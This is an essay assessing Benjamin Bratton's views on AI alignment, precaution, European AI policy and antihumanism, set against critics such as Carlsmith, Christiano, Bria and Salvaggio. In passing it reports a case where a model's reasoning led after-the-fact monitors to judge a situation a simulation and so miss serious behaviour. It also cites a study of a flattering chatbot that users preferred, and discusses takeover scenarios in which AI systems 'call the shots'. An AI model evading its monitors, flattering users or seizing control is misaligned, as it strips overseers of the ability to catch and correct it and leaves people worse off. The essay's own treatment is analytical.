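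Bratton's most down-to-earth example is the calculator. When he was at school, students got in trouble for using one in class, and now they get in trouble for not using one. He said they also reach calculus a year earlier because they no longer spend their time on arithmetic. He wants schools to look for similar gains from AI. As a teacher, he assumes his students use language models and thinks it's his job to set better assignments.

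This is sensible, but the calculator case is easy because everyone agreed that students should learn mathematics, and only the method changed. If an AI discovers something about the brain, people should change their beliefs to match, and hardly anyone disputes that. Whether they should change their goals is a separate question, and Bratton tends not to distinguish the two when he talks about updating culture to fit what is true.

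By 2026 Bratton was making his case in terms of speed. According to Antikythera's *The Singularity will not be Singular + The Stack Decade* (2026), which announced one of his lectures in San Francisco, models improve exponentially while society changes linearly, so an "alignment gap" grows every day. Bratton wants society to evolve along with AI and work out new norms, using open and decentralized models that people can adapt one setting at a time. But if this description of the gap is right, his approach won't close it, because a society that can only change linearly will keep falling behind. Someone could also use the same premise to argue for slowing the models down.

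The most practical version of Bratton's view is a short paper in *Science*, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. In it, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue against the idea that one vast machine mind will improve itself until it surpasses everyone. They think intelligence has always grown by becoming more social, first through larger primate groups, later through language and then through writing and law. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts, for example, didn't need to understand the economy that his accounts helped to run. All three authors work with Google, and James Evans, a sociologist, also co-wrote the earlier *Science* paper comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies.

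They see the same thing inside current models. In related research, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 reads like a debate between several points of view, and that longer thinking alone doesn't account for the models' better answers. Encouraging the debate improved accuracy. The debate appeared when developers rewarded the models only for right answers, without training them to debate.

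Evans and colleagues say that the dominant alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can't scale to billions of agents. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and suggest institutional alignment instead. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they think AI agents will need similar roles and rules. Governments would run AI systems to check the ones companies use. For example, a labor department's AI might audit an employer's hiring software for discrimination. Humans would stay in the loop, and no concentration of intelligence would regulate itself.

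The point about scale isn't quite right, because developers train a model once and every copy carries the result. But one round of training can't supervise how billions of copies deal with each other, and the proposal makes sense for that. Anthropic's incidents give some early evidence on whether machines can check machines. When the company tested its monitoring systems on the transcripts, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. However, a set of monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the most serious case, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the whole thing was a simulation.

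In the *Science* paper, Bratton also moves closer to the people he criticizes. Evans and colleagues say that the government's systems should have "explicitly invested values", and name transparency, equity and due process. They cite the founders of the United States on the need for power to check power. The paper is better for building on eighteenth-century ideas of government, although Bratton had complained in 2023 about people who force planetary computation into eighteenth-century ideas of citizenship.

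### Viable for whom?

The main philosophical objection to Bratton is that his last step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Even if humans are not central in nature, their values may still be the right guide for what they build. David Hume made the general point in 1740, when he noticed that writers on morals slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be.

Bratton's own goal also depends on a value judgment. He wants AI to serve a "viable" planetary future, but a planet covered in bacteria is viable and can stay that way for billions of years. His Long Now question, how complex intelligence could last for 10,000 years, looks more like a standard, but survival alone is a poor one, since a cruel and stupid society might last a very long time. If he means that complex intelligence is worth preserving, he is making a value judgment, and he has to explain why others should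 share it, which he can't do with data from telescopes and climate models.

Carlsmith discusses many of the same issues in "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", a series of essays that he summarized in a lecture at Stanford in October 2024. The series is about the way of thinking about AI risk that he associates with Nick Bostrom and especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, and is not a reply to Bratton. Carlsmith was responding in part to the economist Robin Hanson, who had accused people worried about AI of treating the machines as alien and wanting too much control over the values of the future. He found some of this criticism implausible but thought Hanson was pointing at a real discomfort.

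In the lecture, Carlsmith traces the desire for control to what he calls deep atheism. This is the belief that there is no goodness underneath nature, and that intelligent beings don't come to share the same values as they get smarter. A brilliant chess program, for example, will go on playing chess. Someone who believes both things has no reason to trust nature, or minds in general, to make things turn out well. Competition doesn't help, because it rewards power. To such a person, the only safe course seems to be to take control and make sure that whoever runs the future shares their values.

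Carlsmith finds a good deal of this both plausible and frightening. Applied consistently, it sets people against each other as well as against machines, since even your best friend doesn't share your values exactly. It could also justify a kind of tyranny over future people by fixing their values in advance. He looks for a remedy in ordinary ethics. If your neighbor has a pointless hobby in the backyard, you don't interfere just because you can think of a better use for the space, but you do if someone is being tortured there. We also distinguish between persuading someone with arguments and brainwashing them. He also wants to keep a respect for other beings that doesn't depend on their sharing our values.

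Bratton doesn't think that respecting another being makes anyone safe from it. The series opens with Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears until one ate him. Similarly, an AI might deserve moral consideration and still kill people.

Carlsmith shares Bratton's unease about making every future mind a copy of our own, but his argument doesn't depend on a Copernican trauma. Tolerance and respect for boundaries are human values, so people who hold them already have a reason not to control everything. Deep atheism also challenges Bratton, because if more intelligence doesn't bring better values, we can't expect a good result just because the planet is evolving new kinds of intelligence.

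I think Bratton's best answer is to accept that the standard has to come from human values but deny that those values are finished. People have changed what they care about because of what they learned. For example, evidence about the minds of whales and dolphins changed how many people think about killing whales. A machine aligned with the values of 1700 would have defended slavery. So we shouldn't fix AI to the values of 2026 either, and two-way alignment would be a way to keep learning.

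This answer is strong, but it makes him much less of an outsider. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed aiming AI at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which already treats their present wishes as provisional. Bratton could say that he wants people to do the learning gradually and in public, alongside the machines, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a machine to work out the answer. That difference is real, but it means Bratton needs a way to tell when people have learned something from AI and when it has merely persuaded them, and the participants who preferred the flattering chatbot couldn't be relied on to notice.

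## Bratton's case against precaution, and the charge of antihumanism

Bratton rejects the argument that people should go slowly with AI while they are still learning what they value. He gives his reasons in the essay on grief, a 2025 essay on Europe and his 2026 work on AI agents, and he mixes them with a theory about why others disagree.

### Five kinds of grief

Bratton sorts Western reactions to AI into the five stages that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in 1969 for how dying patients respond to their illness. People in denial say that AI isn't real or isn't intelligent. Angry people, like the crowd that burned a driverless car in San Francisco, see it as an attack on the soul or on freedom, depending on their politics. Bargainers expect ethics, laws and alignment research to bring it under control, and depressed people expect a catastrophe. Those who have reached acceptance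 think AI was inevitable. Bratton suspects this belief is mainly a comfort, because it means nobody is to blame.

The obvious objection is that people's feelings don't tell us whether they are right, since a frightened passenger may have noticed that the plane is losing height. Bratton anticipated this and wrote, "This is not a psychological diagnosis; it is mere typology." He added that real people don't stay in one category and that every stage contains some truth.

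He doesn't keep to this. He finds "neurosis and self-deception" in every stage, says that people may hold whichever view flatters them, and compares one group's mood swings to manic depression. His scheme has no place for someone who has calmly considered the evidence and concluded that AI development should slow down. He puts his own view in a category outside the five stages, which he calls "non-grief". In his 2026 *AGENTWORLD Brief*, a research agenda for a world full of AI agents, he adds another diagnosis, "artificial xenophobia", which likens hostility to AI to hostility to immigrants, though he says the reaction is neither decisive nor pervasive.

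When Bratton compares regulation to bargaining in grief, he also assumes that people can't change the outcome, which he needs to prove. Bargaining couldn't help Kübler-Ross's patients because they were going to die whatever they offered. Regulation may be more like braking before a sharp bend, which can prevent a crash.

### Making rules for something nobody understands

One of Bratton's arguments against the bargainers is that AI ethics blames bad outcomes on particular people's bad intentions, as if correcting the intentions would correct the outcomes. That's a fair complaint about many codes of ethics, since harms such as climate change can occur without anyone intending them. It works less well against the law, because courts can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without asking what it intended, and emissions limits apply to factories whatever their owners' intentions.

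Bratton's main argument is a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He says governments could control the weapons by treaty because they clearly understood the destruction the weapons caused, if not the politics. But he argues that nobody knows what AI's effects will be or even, in the deepest sense, what AI is. Policy will therefore have unintended consequences, and a state that controls AI companies for a while has not gained long-term control of AI.

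Governments, however, were still learning what nuclear weapons did when they made rules for them. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty against testing in the atmosphere.

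The bigger problem is that if nobody can foresee how a law will affect AI, then nobody, including developers, can foresee what a new model will do once a billion people can use it. The precautionary principle, which exists for such cases, holds that when a possible harm is serious enough, people shouldn't wait for certainty before acting to prevent it.

Since ignorance alone doesn't settle the matter for either side, it makes more sense to ask which mistake would be easier to undo. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments because they didn't know how dangerous the results might be. The next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Authorities loosened the rules as the evidence became more reassuring, so if the biologists were too cautious, they lost only some time.

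Bratton has a stronger case against rules that are hard to change. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, had no specific provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. A law that describes today's technology in detail will soon be out of date. But that is an argument for rules that produce information and that lawmakers can revise, such as requirements to test models and report incidents, rather than for leaving AI alone.

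### Did critics hold back Europe?

In *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, published in September 2025, Bratton used Europe as an example of precaution backfiring. He had just been on a panel in Venice about building a European "stack" of chips, networks, cloud services and AI, and thought no other panelist wanted Europe to build the AI. He wrote that Europe had "choked its own creative engineering pipeline with regulation". He argued that a "Critique Industry" of academics and other commentators had justified delay, so talent left and American and Chinese platforms filled the gap.

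Bratton cites Germany's decision to give up nuclear power as a historical warning. He reports that Germany now emits seven times as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as France, and that coal causes about 5,500 excess deaths a year in Germany and about 1,000 in France. Using a World Health Organization estimate of 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl, he concludes that the policy causes the equivalent of 1.25 Chernobyls in Germany every year.

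This attributes nearly all the deaths from German coal to the closure of the reactors. But Germany burned a lot of coal before it closed them, and coal's share of its electricity has fallen by about half since 2000. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. That is still roughly Chernobyl's death toll every four years, so Bratton's point holds, but with fewer deaths.

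The point is harder to apply to AI. Germany's precaution looks like a mistake because decades of operating records showed that reactors were much safer than coal. Bratton had argued a year earlier that AI is not a known entity in this way. The German case shows that people can be too afraid of a technology they have good evidence about, but we can learn little from it about one they don't understand.

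The economist Francesca Bria, who started the EuroStack project and organized the Venice event, answered him in the same magazine with *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty*. She blames three decades of austerity, limits on state aid and neglect of industrial policy. Over the same period, she argues, the American government paid for much of the research behind Silicon Valley and guaranteed it customers. She thinks the problem with European regulation is poor enforcement. She calls diffusion without European infrastructure "the efficient distribution of dependency". Her claim that Bratton wants Europe to consume AI and not build it is unfair, because he repeatedly says that it should build.

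The timing supports Bria. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, 12 years before the EU's data protection law took effect and 18 years before the AI Act did. Those laws may be slowing European AI companies now, but they came too late to be the reason Europe had no cloud company comparable to Amazon.

Some economic history supports Bratton. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* argues that poorer economies have always caught up by adopting foreign technology, and contrasts Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea with Latin American countries that tried to replace imports. However, the governments of Taiwan and South Korea also invested heavily in chosen industries, including chips, which is closer to what Bria wants.

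The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, replied in *Is the Media Studies Cabal in the Room With Us Right Now?* He doubted that a few books and art installations had driven programmers out of Europe. He wrote that people from Britain, Germany and Ukraine together make up about 2% of Silicon Valley's tech workers, and that the 3.4% of trained European tech workers who leave for the United States go mainly for higher pay and lower taxes.

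Some of his other figures don't support his argument. He says that Europe's tech industry has grown sevenfold since 2015, to 3.5 million people. Eurostat, which counts computing specialists in every industry, found about 10 million in the EU in 2024, up by only about 60% in ten years. He also says that Europe still has 180 nuclear plants. He seems to be counting reactors and including Russia and Ukraine, since the EU has about 100. Either way, the total doesn't rebut Bratton's example of Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023. The migration figures don't show whether Europe is losing its best AI researchers, who are few but matter a great deal.

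Still, Salvaggio is right that the essay's main weakness is its evidence: Bratton quotes many critics but doesn't show that any of them changed a law or a company's plans. One can also agree with Bratton that Europe should build more without accepting his explanation for why it hasn't. For example, *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) calls for more investment and European infrastructure but warns that the EU's recent turn toward deregulation could weaken democratic oversight. The Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose models and fine their makers since August 2026, and Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

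### From unlikely to inevitable?

Bratton offers much less argument about depression. He says that expecting the end of the world appeals to people in the AI industry because it makes them very important. By his account, the expectation grew out of work by Nick Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who originally studied low-probability catastrophes. The "low probability part got sidelined", he writes, and people began to treat a runaway superintelligence as inevitable.

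The beginning of this story is doubtful. In 2002, before the institute existed, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster of any kind below 25%. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, estimated the risk from AI alone at one in ten over the next century in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

The end of the story doesn't fit what leading researchers said in 2026. In November, Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at about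 10% in the next year, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). His three-year estimate assumes the AI labs fail to take proactive steps, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

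These numbers are frightening, but they don't describe an inevitable outcome. Christiano's depends explicitly on what the labs do. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who comes closest to Bratton's description and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), campaigns to stop anyone from building superhuman AI, which he would have no reason to do if he thought nothing could help. Bratton's point about self-importance doesn't fit Christiano very well either. Constantin reports that Christiano said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

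Bratton would be right to distrust the precision of such estimates, since they are personal judgments and a takeover isn't the same as extinction. But his own brief gives "P(DOOM) = LOW" with no number.

The closest he comes to arguing for it is his case, with Evans and colleagues, against the idea of a single all-powerful machine mind. They warn that fear of such a mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". Even if they are right, that rules out only one kind of catastrophe. Christiano spoke of AI systems in the plural, and a society of a trillion agents might be just as hard to stop as a single mind.

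### Spreading it widely

Bratton's alternative to precaution is diffusionism, the view that making general machine intelligence cheap and widespread will be disruptive but overwhelmingly positive. In the essay on Europe he argues that a few cities and universities have kept professional knowledge artificially scarce, and that the people with the least access stand to gain the most. He mentions a 70-year-old history professor on his faculty committee who had spent four hours talking to an AI about Lucretius and said it was the most fun he'd had in a long time. He also cites OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Both examples show that people like the technology, but the research on flattering chatbots found that people can like a model that makes them behave worse.

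The *AGENTWORLD Brief* draws the policy conclusion that two-way alignment needs "deep and rapid diffusion rather than pre-coordination from above." In a table of changes, it recommends replacing top-down regulation with a bottom-up search for uses, and finding problems by running into them rather than trying to prevent them by modeling them in advance.

This is how people have learned to live with most technologies, and it often works better than planning. But it requires the early failures to be small enough to recover from. If Christiano is even roughly right, the worst failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Bratton's preference for open and decentralized AI raises a similar problem, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't take them back. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off. But a few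 companies with sole control of the best models might become very hard to dislodge, and Bratton is right to count that as a danger.

Some of Bratton's collaborators have a stake in this debate. He gave the March 2026 lecture on open AI with Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized AI, and, like his co-authors on the *Science* paper, he works with Google. Salvaggio points out that the Berggruen Institute funds both his research program and the magazine that published his attack on the critics. None of this refutes anything he says, and the same magazine published Bria's reply. But Bratton tells readers to be suspicious of critics' motives and "the motives of their funders", and by that standard readers should examine his claims about who will benefit just as closely.

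### Are humans an afterthought?

In July 2026 Bratton gave a lecture in London about Agentworld, his name for a society in which AI agents vastly outnumber people. Central Saint Martins' announcement, *What is Agency?* (2026), asks whether advanced AI will leave humans "to manage the illusion of control". Agents would run the material world. People would become a kind of leisure class who watched "placebo dashboards", treated politics as entertainment, and felt like the protagonists of a machine they no longer controlled.

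Apart from the jokes, this is very close to what Christiano means by a takeover. In both pictures AI systems make the important decisions and people can't do much about it. Christiano calls that a terrible situation and thinks many people might die. Bratton presents his picture as a question, and elsewhere in the brief he imagines people still setting values and overseeing the machines. But if he thinks people are at all likely to lose control, he can call the probability of doom low only because he doesn't count that loss as doom.

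His idea of non-grief helps explain why. It means accepting that AI has changed what people can believe about themselves, without mourning the old belief or treating today's AI as inevitable or final. Bratton's example is James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicted that electronic beings would replace humans as the planet's leading intelligence, and he was content with that. Bratton admires his calm and writes that "grief is not what I feel." He sees the change as another phase in the evolution that produced us.

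Lovelock was calm because he thought that electronic beings would also need a cool planet, and so would want to preserve the living things that keep it cool. That gives them more reason to preserve forests and plankton than people, and Lovelock suggested that they might see us much as we see plants. Bratton insists that the trauma "does not mean that humans are irrelevant, are replaceable", but he doesn't explain what would stop more capable machines from replacing them.

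Two reviews of Bratton's earlier books had already accused him of antihumanism, though neither review is mainly about AI. ArtReview's *‘A System to be Managed’* discusses *The Revenge of the Real* (2021), in which Bratton used the pandemic to argue for competent government on a planetary scale, informed by constant measurement. The reviewer complained that he saw society only as a system to manage and had nothing to say about what human life is for. In *Architectures of Managerial Triumphalism*, the sociologist R. Joshua Scannell called *The Stack* often brilliant but thought it treated humans as an afterthought. He wanted to know who would die if Bratton's imagined futures went one way rather than another.

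Scannell also asked what was so radical about saying that humans are not at the center. He argued that capitalism grew by treating most people as less than human and disposable, including those whom slave traders shipped as cargo. This is a good objection to the whole idea of a Copernican trauma, because many people never had the privileged place that such a discovery is supposed to take away.

Bratton is an antihumanist in the sense that he denies that humans are the center of the universe or fully understand their own minds, but so were Copernicus and Freud. The charge is wrong if it means that he doesn't care what happens to people. He attacks Germany's energy policy because it kills people, and he defends cheap AI because he thinks it will help those whom universities and companies have shut out. The charge of technocracy also fits him less well than it did when he called for strong planetary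 government against a virus, because he now wants AI to develop from the bottom up.

ArtReview's complaint does apply to self-government. Bratton writes much more about whether people will be safe, prosperous and interested in an AI society than about whether they will still decide how to live. He often says that they never had as much control as they thought. That may be true, but people with little control over their future can still object to losing what they have.
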